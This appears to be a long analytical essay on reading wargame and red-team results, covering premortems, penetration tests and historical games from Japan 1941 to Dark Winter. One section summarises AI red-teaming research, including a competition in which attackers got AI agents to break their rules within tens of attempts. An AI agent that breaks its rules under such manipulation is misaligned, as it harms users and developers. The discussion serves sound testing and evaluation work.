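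The report suggests several reasons why its results were more favourable than those of classified games. Classified games may focus on the first few days of a war, before American reinforcements arrive. They may rely more on umpires' opinions, or overrate China as a precaution. They may build up their results from the performance of individual weapons and so underestimate how slow and difficult a landing is. Matthew Cancian, one of the report's authors, was running classified games at the Naval War College, but the report bases this comparison on public descriptions and calls its explanations "informed guesses".

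The classified games may also be closer to the truth on some points. Their designers have better data on weapons, and CSIS may have been too generous to the American side. Hyten said that Blue lost access to its networks almost immediately. Heginbotham and colleagues assumed that cyberattacks would be only moderately effective, and their appendix lists no game in which American networks collapse, so their 24 games give no reason to worry less about that danger.

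People will overestimate the chance of defeat if they read games designed to stress a plan as a forecast. Suppose a war over the island could begin in 100 equally likely ways and Blue would lose in 20 of them. The designers have time for ten games. They pick eight of the 20 losing openings, because the plan needs work there, and two from the rest. Blue loses eight games out of ten, although its chance of losing the war is 20 per cent.

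The same eight games could still be very useful. If the missile batteries stop firing in every game because the relay is gone, the ministry has found a possible weakness, and engineers can check whether the real batteries depend on the real relay. They can confirm the fault without knowing how likely the scenario is, though the ministry will need some idea of the likelihood to decide how much to spend on fixing it. Ochmanek, whose blunt remark helped spread the belief that America loses, later said that the main purpose of such games is "to evaluate American vulnerabilities".

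### From eight losses to a recommendation

The ministry's press office might write, "Wargames show that the island has an 80 per cent chance of falling." This is a bad finding because it presents a tally as a forecast, omits the destroyed relay and treats five teams as ten independent tests.

A defensible version is longer:

> The invader held the port on day ten in eight of ten games, all of which began with the loss of the radio relay. Five teams played twice each. Four lost both games after their batteries stopped receiving targets. The fifth laid telephone lines to its spotters and won both. The games suggest that the plan depends too heavily on the relay. They do not show how likely it is that the relay will fail or that the island will fall.

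Even here, the telephone lines may not explain the two wins, because the fifth team may simply have been better. The ministry could test this by recruiting new teams and giving the lines to half of them at random.

It might then recommend laying telephone lines before buying more launchers. That advice needs premises from outside the game:

- An enemy could destroy the real relay early in a war. The red team's report supports this.
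- Buried lines would survive a bombardment and carry targets quickly enough. Field trials could test this.
- The lines would be cheaper or ready sooner than a second relay. The ministry needs prices and delivery dates.
- Delaying the launchers would not create a greater danger. Commanders have to judge this, and the minister has to accept the risk.

Blue's eight losses in ten games meet the condition the general set for delaying the launcher order, even though the interval is too wide to show that Blue would lose most games of this design in the long run. The general could object that he never meant games that began without the relay. That objection would be fair if he had raised it before play, but suspicious if he thought of it after seeing the score.

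### A form for reporting the result

A one-page form can keep the conditions attached to the result as it passes from analysts to officials and journalists. NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook treats players' decisions as essential to a wargame, so the form should record who played and which decisions changed the outcome. It should also include the handbook's warning about validation under unsupported uses.

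| Entry | The island game |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the batteries keep the invader out of the port for ten days after losing the relay? |
| Fixed assumptions | The invader lands and does not blockade. The relay fails on the first night. Allies stay out. |
| Runs | Ten games by five teams of serving officers, two games each. The report includes every game. |
| Variation | Four teams lost twice and one won twice. The port fell between day six and day nine. |
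| Dissent | One umpire thought the rules for fighting in the port favoured the invader. Two players doubted that crews could lay the lines in time. |
| What would reverse the result | Telephone lines to the spotters may do so. Nobody tested a higher missile hit rate or a faster relief force. |
| Uses it does not support | Estimating the chance of war or defeat, deciding how many launchers to buy, or claiming to have validated the plan or the telephone lines. |

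The entry for runs should include abandoned games and rehearsals, or a sponsor could play 15 games and report only the 10 he liked. The entry for dissent should give each dissenter's name or role and specific reasons, so that someone can check them. If the umpire is right about the port rules, for instance, the designers can change those rules and replay the last few days of each lost game.

Sponsors will find the entry on reversing the result the hardest to fill in, because they have to look for the conditions under which their conclusion fails. Heginbotham and colleagues did this in their Ragnarok game, where they took away the American bases in Japan and left American bombers unable to affect the battle, and China won. A reader who doubts that Japan would allow the use of those bases therefore knows which part of the main finding to question.

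## Using a red team and reading what it reports

The island ministry's case for laying telephone lines began when its red team discovered that the batteries depended on one radio relay. Red teams find such faults because they look for them deliberately. This also makes their reports easy to misread, because the faults they list are not a fair sample of how a plan or system performs.

"Red teaming" covers very different kinds of work. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), it mostly means critical thinking, using structured methods to uncover biases, weak assumptions and flawed logic. Computer security firms use the term for a mock attack, and AI developers use it for attempts to make a model misbehave. Readers need to know what the team did to understand its report.

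### Playing the adversary

The UK Ministry of Defence calls a group that takes the enemy's point of view a "red cell". The *Red Teaming Handbook* tells members to study the adversary's circumstances, beliefs, motives and values, and work out its attitude to the question at hand. They list what would encourage it to act and what would hold it back, then write the plan it might follow. They need expert knowledge of the adversary. They should work apart from the planners, so that they don't rely on secrets a real enemy wouldn't have.

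A red team should stop planners from assuming that the enemy thinks as they do. The handbook's example is Pearl Harbor. American officials knew that Japan's leaders considered an attack on the United States risky and doubted they could win a long war, so the officials concluded that Japan would not attack. According to the handbook, understanding the Japanese mindset would have shown them that an attack was more likely than their intelligence suggested. But a red cell in 1941 might have proposed Pearl Harbor along with five other targets, and without hindsight nobody would have known which one to prepare for.

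A good red-team report identifies a move the plan can't counter, as Van Riper's force did when it struck first in 2002. If the island's red cell proposes a blockade, the planners need a response to a blockade, but the proposal doesn't show that the enemy has chosen one.

### Checking assumptions

An assumptions check needs a written plan, people willing to question it and access to the evidence behind it. The reviewers mark every assumption the plan states, then look for unstated ones, which often occur near phrases such as "typically" or "experience has shown". For each assumption, they ask how well the evidence supports it and what would happen if it were false. The longer version in the UK handbook ends with the reviewers rating each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported.

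The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a US Army school, taught a quick way to choose which assumption to examine first. Its *Red Team Handbook*, which is not official doctrine, has reviewers keep only the assumptions that must be true for the plan to work, draw lines between those that depend on each other, and start with the one that has the most lines. But the most connected assumption isn't always the weakest. In the island plan, "crews generally receive targets within five minutes" might connect to a dozen other assumptions and be well supported by trials, while "the enemy will land" connects to only two and has no support.

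"Unsupported" means nobody has produced evidence for the assumption. It may still be true, so sponsors should check it before they make a new plan.

### Arguing that the plan will fail

Pope Sixtus V introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In the UK version for planners, somebody argues that a finished plan will fail and explains why. That person should preferably be a team member who had little part in writing the plan, and the role should rotate. UFMCS taught a more demanding version, in which the critic states the opposite of the accepted view and builds the best case for it, using both new evidence and evidence the planners ignored.

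Devil's advocacy can expose faulty reasoning and neglected facts. The critic's reasons deserve more weight than the conclusion, which the role required. An officer assigned to argue against the island plan would have called it a failure whatever she thought of it.

A premortem also begins with failure, but everyone takes part. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly, and the group explains why. UFMCS had participants write down their reasons alone before sharing them one at a time, so that nobody could simply agree with the senior officer. The UK handbook adds a way of tracing each failure back to its cause. For the island, a group might reason as follows:

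1. The port fell on day eight.
2. The batteries had stopped firing because they had no targets.
3. The enemy had destroyed the relay that carried the targets.
4. The planners had bought only one relay.

The group stops there because it has reached a decision that the planners can change. UFMCS recommended holding the premortem before the wargame, which lets designers test some of the suggested failures during the game.

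A premortem needs people who know the plan well and feel safe criticising it. It produces a list of plausible ways the plan could fail. Even 40 good reasons do not show that failure is likely, because the leader told the group to assume the plan had failed.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Experiments support devil's advocacy, though less strongly than many of its promoters suggest. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled laboratory experiments. People who received an expert's recommendation and a critique of it did better overall than those who received only the recommendation. Schwenk found no clear overall advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The US Army version of devil's advocacy partly resembles dialectical inquiry, so these results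 better support the simpler UK version.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a person who really disagreed with the majority to groups that included a devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three advocates. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

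These findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, whereas Nemeth compared one with a real dissenter. An assigned critic may well be better than none but still a poor substitute for a real dissenter. The findings don't show that appointing a devil's advocate protects a group from conformity, or that the role is useless. Both bodies of work also come from the laboratory, where no one's promotion depended on the answer. If an officer on the island staff already doubts the mobile batteries, the general should ask for her reasons before appointing a devil's advocate.

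### What the premortem experiments found

The best-known claim for the premortem concerns a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the method, wrote in Harvard Business Review's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that their research had found that treating an outcome as already settled improved people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent. Collins reviews the evidence in *The premortem*, calls it "thin", and points out that people in the research who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the word "correctly".

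Klein also co-authored an early direct test of the premortem, led by Beth Veinott in 2010. In it, 178 university students assessed a plan for a campus lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

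Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The experiment could not show whether the students were, because nobody carried out the plan. The later rise in confidence is just as hard to interpret, since the students may have fixed the plan or merely reassured themselves.

A 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff is more informative because it measured the quality of the ideas. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying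 the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the scenario was based on.

This is good evidence that the method can help experts. But the study used only one scenario, and teammates influence each other, so it is closer to a comparison of about 20 teams than of 101 individuals.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a plan for responding to a university security breach. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between groups and individuals, and concluded that working in groups did no harm. That conclusion is too strong, because such a small experiment could easily miss a real difference.

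*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. They predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but also led them to blame more of their imagined failure on luck, the weather and other things outside their control. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. The participants worked alone on small personal tasks, so a team reviewing a military plan may behave differently. A planner can still check for the same problem by counting how many of the listed causes someone could act on.

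A field study found a similar gap between identifying a problem and acting on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, on year-long projects. Teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of addressing them. Many of the reasons concerned overly complex games, but few teams simplified their designs.

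Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina, and judged the method favourably. But the group chose the site because people there already credited premortems with greatly improving their work. The review is therefore better evidence that project teams can keep the practice going for years than that it prevents failures.

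### Attacking the real system

In a penetration test, a client and a team of testers agree on which computer systems the testers may attack and when, and on what is off limits. The testers look for weaknesses, confirm that they can exploit them and rank them by severity. The client then fixes them, and ideally the testers return to check the fixes. A red team in computer security usually has a narrower goal, such as reaching a missile battery's targeting data, and tries to get there without being noticed, so it tests the defenders as well as their equipment.

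Clients choosing between a red team and a penetration test often buy the wrong one. According to The Cyber Scheme (2026), a UK cyber-testing body, the lack of standard definitions and a belief that red teaming is "better" than penetration testing have confused the market. A client who pays more for a red team may get a shorter list of faults, because a team that has found one quiet way in has little reason to look for others. Its report describes that way in and whether anyone noticed. A penetration test usually covers the agreed systems more thoroughly but may reveal little about whether the staff would detect an intruder.

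### Three faults in two weeks

Suppose the ministry hires a team to attack the network that carries targets to the batteries. After two weeks the team reports three faults: a shared password, a server without its latest security update and an old account that nobody had closed. The ministry can confirm each of them. An official then asks how many faults are left.

If a red team reports three faults in a network, its report doesn't show how many remain. If the network had four faults and the team had a 75 per cent chance of finding each one, it would find exactly three about 42 per cent of the time. If the network had 30 faults and the team had a 10 per cent chance of finding each one, it would find exactly three about 24 per cent of the time. Finding three would be unsurprising in either case, but it would leave one fault in the first and 27 in the second.

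A second team could help. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose a second team, working without the first team's report, finds four faults, and two of them are ones that the first team had found. The estimated total is

3 × 4 / 2 = 6

The teams have found five different faults between them, so about one remains. If they had found only one fault in common, the estimate would be 12 faults in total, with six still hidden. A difference of one shared fault is enough to double or halve the estimate, so nobody should take either number literally. The method also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Both teams will probably find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

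The ministry also can't tell from the three faults how often the network would fail. If the team made 60 attempts and three succeeded, the 5 per cent success rate depends on which attacks the team chose to try. A real attacker could use the shared password every day, while the unpatched server might never matter because it holds only canteen menus. The ministry would have to study the consequences of each fault separately.

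The terms of the test matter as much as the count. The ministry excluded the company that supplies the drone pictures, so the report doesn't cover attacks through the supplier. The team had ten working days, while a hostile state could spend a year. To save time, the team also started with an ordinary staff account, so its results show what an intruder could do with such an account. Finding out how hard it is to get one would take another test. Starting without the account would have been more realistic, but the team might have spent all ten days trying to get in and learned nothing about the network inside.

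A sound summary would read: "In ten working days, the team found three faults, one of which gave access to targeting data. The team started from a staff account and did not test the supplier." The ministry should repair all three faults, but it shouldn't then announce that the network is secure, or conclude from the short list that the network was nearly secure to begin with.

### Who wants the criticism

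An outside team has no stake in the plan, which is the best reason for hiring one. According to the *Red Teaming Handbook*, the sponsor should set the question, give the team the authority it needs and be ready to act on what it finds. The UK Ministry of Defence has also tried a permanent office, which Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) describes as having a "challenge function" that gives the Defence Secretary independent advice. Direct access to the minister lets such an office bypass the officials whose plans it criticises, but the minister must still want to listen.

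Using an independent red team has drawbacks. Planners may resent outsiders or dismiss them as ignorant, and the handbook warns that an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team for "hatchet jobs". If the general asks for a review of his rival's sea-mine plan but never of his own missile batteries, the red team may find real faults in the mine plan, but it would still be unfair to compare the two on that basis.

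Formal red teams are also slow and expensive, so the UK handbook encourages ordinary staff to use quick red-team methods themselves. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, draws on doctrine, historical cases and interviews to argue that the US Army should place trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions. This would give junior commanders criticism in time to use it, but the critics would work alongside the staff whose work they question and might depend on that staff's commander for their next promotion. A team under that pressure can mislead even if every fault it reports is real, by concentrating on faults that are easy to fix. Having someone outside the unit write the red-team members' appraisals would reduce the risk.

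Some sponsors only want to be able to say that a red team has looked at the plan. This can be worse than no review because, as the handbook warns, a challenge that people don't take seriously can raise confidence in a plan that nobody has really tested. The timing often reveals this motive, as when a sponsor commissions a game after the launcher contract is signed. A sponsor who wants a real test can require the staff to reply in writing to each finding, saying whether they have fixed the fault, dispute it or accept the risk, and who made that decision.

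In his 2015 book *Red Team*, Micah Zenko describes a sincere red team whose sponsors did too little with its work. Before September 2001, a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration repeatedly got mock weapons and explosives past airport security. The team warned the aviation authorities about these failures, but airport security remained weak. Acting on the warnings might not have prevented the attacks of 11 September, because some of the hijackers' small knives were allowed at the time.

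In Zenko's account of the search for Osama bin Laden, officials used a red team better. Before the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan, they asked a few analysts from outside the original team to review the evidence that he lived there. The most sceptical put the chance at about 40 per cent, well below the estimates of the analysts who had built the case. President Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't prove the sceptic wrong, because things with a 40 per cent chance happen often. The review was useful because the president learned from it how uncertain the evidence was.

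In its handbook, the UK Ministry of Defence cites the Chilcot Inquiry's finding that the British government had presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. The ministry sees a "strong argument" that red teaming could have led to a better outcome. Red teaming might well have exposed the weak assumptions, but the ministry offers no evidence that the government would have changed course.

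### Adversarial testing of AI models

In AI red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions or leaking private data. The developer first has to define what counts as a failure. Testers then write inputs, record the model's responses and judge them against that definition. If the developer then retrains the model or adds a filter, the testers should try again. Testers need access to the version the public will use, time to vary their approach, and experts who can tell whether an answer about a subject like chemistry is actually dangerous. A successful attempt shows that the failure is possible in that version, but if testers find no failures, their attempts may just have been too weak to produce one.

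In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming was a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them. They examined published cases and research and found little agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it, what they should test and what should happen to the results. They thought it useful for some purposes but objected to presenting it as the answer to every possible risk.

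Later work suggests that practice has become more skilled but not much more consistent. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft draw on their company's experience. They distinguish red teaming, which can discover new kinds of harm, from benchmarks, which measure known kinds repeatably. They also found conventional software faults, including an outdated component in a video-processing application that a team would probably have missed if it had only typed questions into the model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar and colleagues argue that the field focuses too much on flaws in individual models and neglects the people and systems around them. They want it to return to the broader critical thinking from which red teaming came, which is close to what the two military handbooks teach.

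*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose results are easy to misread. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks, to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 per cent. That figure is the success rate of deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show how often the agents would misbehave in ordinary use. It also understates an attacker's chance of success, since an attacker can keep trying. Even if each attempt had only an independent 2 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 87 per cent of the time. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

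Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has done any such testing. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., February 2026) covers 30 prominent agents. It found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of those developers may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, and there are good reasons not to publish the details of an attack that still works. But a developer can, without helping an attacker, report the number of testers, their hours, their access, the version they tested and the number of faults still open. If a company announces only that "experts red-teamed the model", readers can't tell whether the testing took an afternoon or a month of serious work.

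### Faults that people found and repaired

It is unfair to call a red team theatre when its findings lead to repairs. Some of these repairs are small. Klein describes a premortem on a military project to help planners of air campaigns. A previously quiet team member pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. They used it, and Klein credits it with helping the project succeed.

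In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported on a red-team exercise at another federal agency. Its team got deep into that agency's network and stayed there for about five months without the defenders noticing. The team then revealed itself, worked with the defenders on their weaknesses, and reported that they became faster at responding to the methods it had used. The exercise gave the agency evidence of a problem that a list of software faults would not have shown, but improving against a familiar team doesn't guarantee the same improvement against a new attacker.

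AI developers have also made repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI described tests of its products by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The British testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI says it made changes in response. This is the company's own account, but it names the product and the testers, so others can ask the testers about it. OpenAI had also given the British team internal details of how the safeguards worked, which probably helped it find weaknesses that a team without those details would have missed in the same time.

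## Deciding on the strength of a game: results taken as permission and results ignored

Officials who act on a wargame can seldom test their decision afterwards, as an engineer can test the repair of a fault that a red team found. They may start a war, cancel a weapon or vaccinate millions of people and never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so they have to work out beforehand how far the game supports the choice.

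### Five premises

Suppose the island ministry runs ten more games with new teams, this time giving every battery a telephone line to its spotters. The defenders hold the port until day ten in nine of them. The general concludes that the island is safe and proposes to cancel the relief force. To justify this from the games, he needs five premises:

1. The game included the features that matter most to the real outcome.
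2. The players behaved enough like the people they represented.
3. The result survives reasonable changes to the scenario, the rules and the players.
4. The proposed action is the one the players tried.
5. Someone has weighed the costs and risks that lay outside the game.

His proposal fails because none of the ten games tested it. In every game, a relief force was due on day ten, so the invader had to hurry. Without that force, the invader could wait for the missiles to run out.

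Only part of the evidence for these premises can come from a game.

| Premise | What the game can supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It included the features that matter | A list of what the designers put in | Trials, history and intelligence about what matters |
| The players were realistic | Their choices and reasons | Knowledge of the real leaders and the pressures on them |
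| The result survives changes | Replays | A judgement of which changes are reasonable |
| The action is the same | A record of the moves | The actual order, for comparison |
| Someone has weighed outside costs | At most the costs the designers chose to count | Prices, casualties, politics, the chance that the scenario occurs, and the alternatives |

If a minister is 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and they are independent, she should be only about 33 per cent sure that they all hold (0.8^5 = 0.328). If any premise is false, the action may still be right, but the case for it has to rest on something other than the game.

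How much evidence an official needs before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Finding out whether the relay has a backup takes a phone call, so a single game is reason enough to do it. Cancelling the relief force could lose the island, so that decision needs more support. A game's warning against a plan can therefore be reason to respond long before anyone has proved the warning right.

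### Japan's Total War Research Institute, 1941

Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) follows the usual retelling, in which a Japanese government institute concluded in late August 1941 that Japan would lose any war with the United States. Japan attacked in December, so the story seems to show leaders ignoring a correct prediction.

The players' own summaries, translated into English as *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War*, are less clear-cut. The players formed a mock cabinet and governed "Blue Country", plainly Japan, from August 1941 to October 1942. Letters stand for the other countries, but most are easy to identify. The cabinet received news of what those countries did as the game went on, and a Supreme Command pressed it to fight.

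The ministers disagreed throughout. In October they argued until midnight over whether to move against the Dutch East Indies in one month or three. In December the cabinet backed the premier's call for caution towards the United States, but gave way at a conference with the Supreme Command. Air raids then burned 32,000 houses in Tokyo. The fleet won a "great victory", but American attacks grew fiercer. In July 1942 the cabinet could not agree to fight the Soviet Union as well, because some ministers were convinced that the nation could not provide the necessary supplies, but according to the war minister's summary, the government eventually decided to do so.

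The summaries for the cabinet, the foreign minister and the war minister describe a country running short of almost everything, but they don't say that Japan would lose. If the institute reached that conclusion, someone inferred it from the play. The inference would have been reasonable as far as supplies go, since anyone could compare the demands on shipping and labour with real production. The game was a much poorer guide to whether the United States would accept a settlement after early defeats, as Japan's leaders were counting on it to do, because that depended on American politics and the players were Japanese officials.

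The record is marked secret and addressed to the institute's director, secretary and staff, so it doesn't show what the country's leaders heard. They had similar warnings from other sources. Friar Musings reports that the War Ministry and army intelligence had reached similar estimates, and Wada writes in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that army and navy planners expected a long total war. The Japanese archive JACAR records that Prime Minister Konoe discussed the pros and cons of war with four ministers on 12 October. His cabinet resigned four days later, and Tojo formed the government that went to war. Leaders who disregarded their own intelligence staff probably had reasons for wanting war that no game would have changed.

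Cultural Japan's *Total War Institute of Japan* lists a record of the August games as a postwar court exhibit, along with an excerpt from it. Readers have therefore used the same games to show that officials foresaw defeat and, it seems, that they were planning aggression. Neither conclusion is safe without other evidence. A mock minister's vote to invade shows what one player thought sensible in August, when the real cabinet had not yet decided.

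### SIGMA, 1964

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the SIGMA games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967 to test American strategies before the government committed to them. According to the catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the first game of 1964 had three teams of about 15 players, two moves and free adjudication. The teams represented the United States and South Vietnam, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and China. A second game that year had no Chinese team.

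*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games' result hardly varied over five years. The American side bombed, North Vietnam kept fighting, and the war dragged on and became unpopular in the United States. A player on the 1962 red team explained that his side meant to win even if it took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

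The players included senior officials such as the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay. The games made CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball less confident in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, complained that they stressed human emotions over rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson, who began sustained bombing in early 1965. The New York Times, summarising the Pentagon Papers, reported that the bombing also went ahead despite a contrary judgement within the government.

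"Demonstrated" was too strong, because under free adjudication the umpires decided whether bombing would break North Vietnam's will, and the result depended heavily on what they already believed. In 1966 the American team and the umpires were still arguing about whether it would. One of the plainest warnings from 1964 also concerned South Vietnamese air and commando raids rather than American bombing. The game's director wrote that the North could probably absorb whatever the South could then deliver, which was far less than the United States could drop.

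LeMay had therefore raised a fair question, and the staff could have tested it by replaying a move with bombing twice as destructive. If the umpires had still thought the North would fight on, his objection would have been much weaker. McNamara's objection was worse, because the bombing was meant to change what people in Hanoi were willing to do, and counting destroyed bridges could not show whether it would.

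Both men also had to make their own case, because showing that a game was unfair to airpower does not show that bombing will work. The advocates of bombing needed evidence about the enemy's will at least as much as Ball did, and they were proposing the costlier and less reversible course.

### Desert Crossing, 1999

US Central Command, then led by General Anthony Zinni, sponsored Desert Crossing. In *What Went Wrong in Iraq*, a 2008 talk, Zinni says the idea came after American air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. Kuwaiti and Jordanian contacts told him the strikes had shaken Saddam Hussein's government and that the country might fall apart. Zinni had a plan for defeating the Iraqi army but none for the chaos that could follow.

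The Hoover Institution dates the event to 28–30 June 1999. Strother (2006), in *Post-Saddam Iraq*, puts the games in late April, but his list of documents shows a preparatory intelligence conference at that time. More than 70 people from the State and Defense departments, the CIA and other agencies discussed a draft plan. The event was closer to a seminar than a contest between opposing players, so its findings are the considered opinions of informed people. Participants warned that rival groups would bid for power, that Iraq could split along religious and ethnic lines, and that a new government might look weak or subservient to outsiders.

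Strother published the documents in November 2006, when the occupation was going badly. CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* quotes Thomas Blanton, director of the archive that obtained them, as saying the game suggested that Iraq would have become a failed state "even with 400,000 troops on the ground". Desert Crossing can't support that claim, or the opposing claim that more troops would have saved the occupation, because nobody compared a large force with a small one. Zinni says the figure of 380,000 to 400,000 came from earlier games under his predecessor, so the participants started with it.

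A better question is whether the event applied to the 2003 invasion at all. A Horse of Peas' *Desert Crossing* (2007), a post on a gaming blog, points out that the scenario mostly concerned events inside Iraq that might draw the Americans in. Zinni remembers discussing both a collapse and an invasion. The participants also agreed that the United States would stay out without coalition support, except in the direst circumstances. The seminar was therefore a weak test of the 2003 war plan. But its warnings about guarding borders and keeping order still applied, because occupiers have to do both however the old government falls.

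Zinni asked the State Department and other agencies to help plan for reconstruction, but they told him they weren't set up for planning. His own staff then listed the necessary tasks, including keeping the Iraqi army together and the state factories open. He retired in 2000. When war looked likely, he called his old headquarters to recommend Desert Crossing and was told they had never heard of it.

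That answer suggests people had forgotten the seminar rather than rejected it. Staff officers change posts every few years, and *A Horse of Peas* notes that most participants had come from other parts of the government and took what they learned with them. Zinni does say he heard second-hand that officials had called the main war plan's assumptions too pessimistic. In February 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld publicly called the idea of needing several hundred thousand troops "far from the mark", according to The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006).

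Officials paid hardly any more attention to studies that involved no game. An Army War College team under Crane and Terrill listed 135 tasks for rebuilding Iraq. The U.S. Army's *On Point II* describes several groups that planned for the aftermath, while the main commands and the Pentagon focused on the fighting. If officials had failed to act on game results because they distrusted games, they would probably have paid more attention to the studies.

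### Dark Winter, 2001

Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise in which Sam Nunn played the president, is the case most often credited with changing policy. On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former officials played the National Security Council in three meetings spread over 14 imagined days. According to the script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), controllers gave them briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* reports that vaccine and hospital beds ran short, state and federal authorities clashed, and the leaders knew little about what an attack would do.

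The exercise is better known for its casualty figures. Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, a critical column, gives three million cases and a million deaths within two months. Most of that toll follows from two inputs: 3,000 people infected at the start and ten new infections from each case. The table carries those inputs through three rounds of infection and compares the results with those from lower infection rates.

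| New infections per case | First round | Second round | Third round | Total, with the first 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 120,000 |
| 3, then 0.25 | 9,000 | 2,250 | about 560 | about 14,800 |

The last row uses rates from a later smallpox exercise, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), the successor to the centre that helped design Dark Winter. An outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The calculations are crude because they leave out differences between places and people, but they show that the transmission rate can change the toll more than 200-fold even if every player makes the same decisions.

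The designers had some basis for a high transmission rate. Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972*, says they relied largely on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, but objects that they ignored why it was so severe. It fell mainly on Kosovan Albanians, a marginalised group with little public health provision. If those conditions drove the spread, the same rate may not apply to Oklahoma City, where the imagined attack began. It is also reasonable to worry that the rate was too low. Scientific American pointed out that most transmission data came from Africa before 1977 and that the virus might behave quite differently in modern cities full of unvaccinated people. The designers also guessed at immunity, assuming that 20 per cent of Americans were protected, a figure that Duffy, a magazine writer, calls a matter of debate.

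Uncertainty of this kind justifies trying a severe case, provided readers know that it is one. The organisers' page, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, now describes the exercise as a training resource and its modelling inputs as fictional. But in December 2001 an Ohio newspaper, The Vindicator, told readers in *Dark Winter* that federal officials had run a "federal simulation". A university centre and its partners had run the exercise, and Lakoff's *Unprepared* places it within an effort by biodefence advocates to convince officials of the danger.

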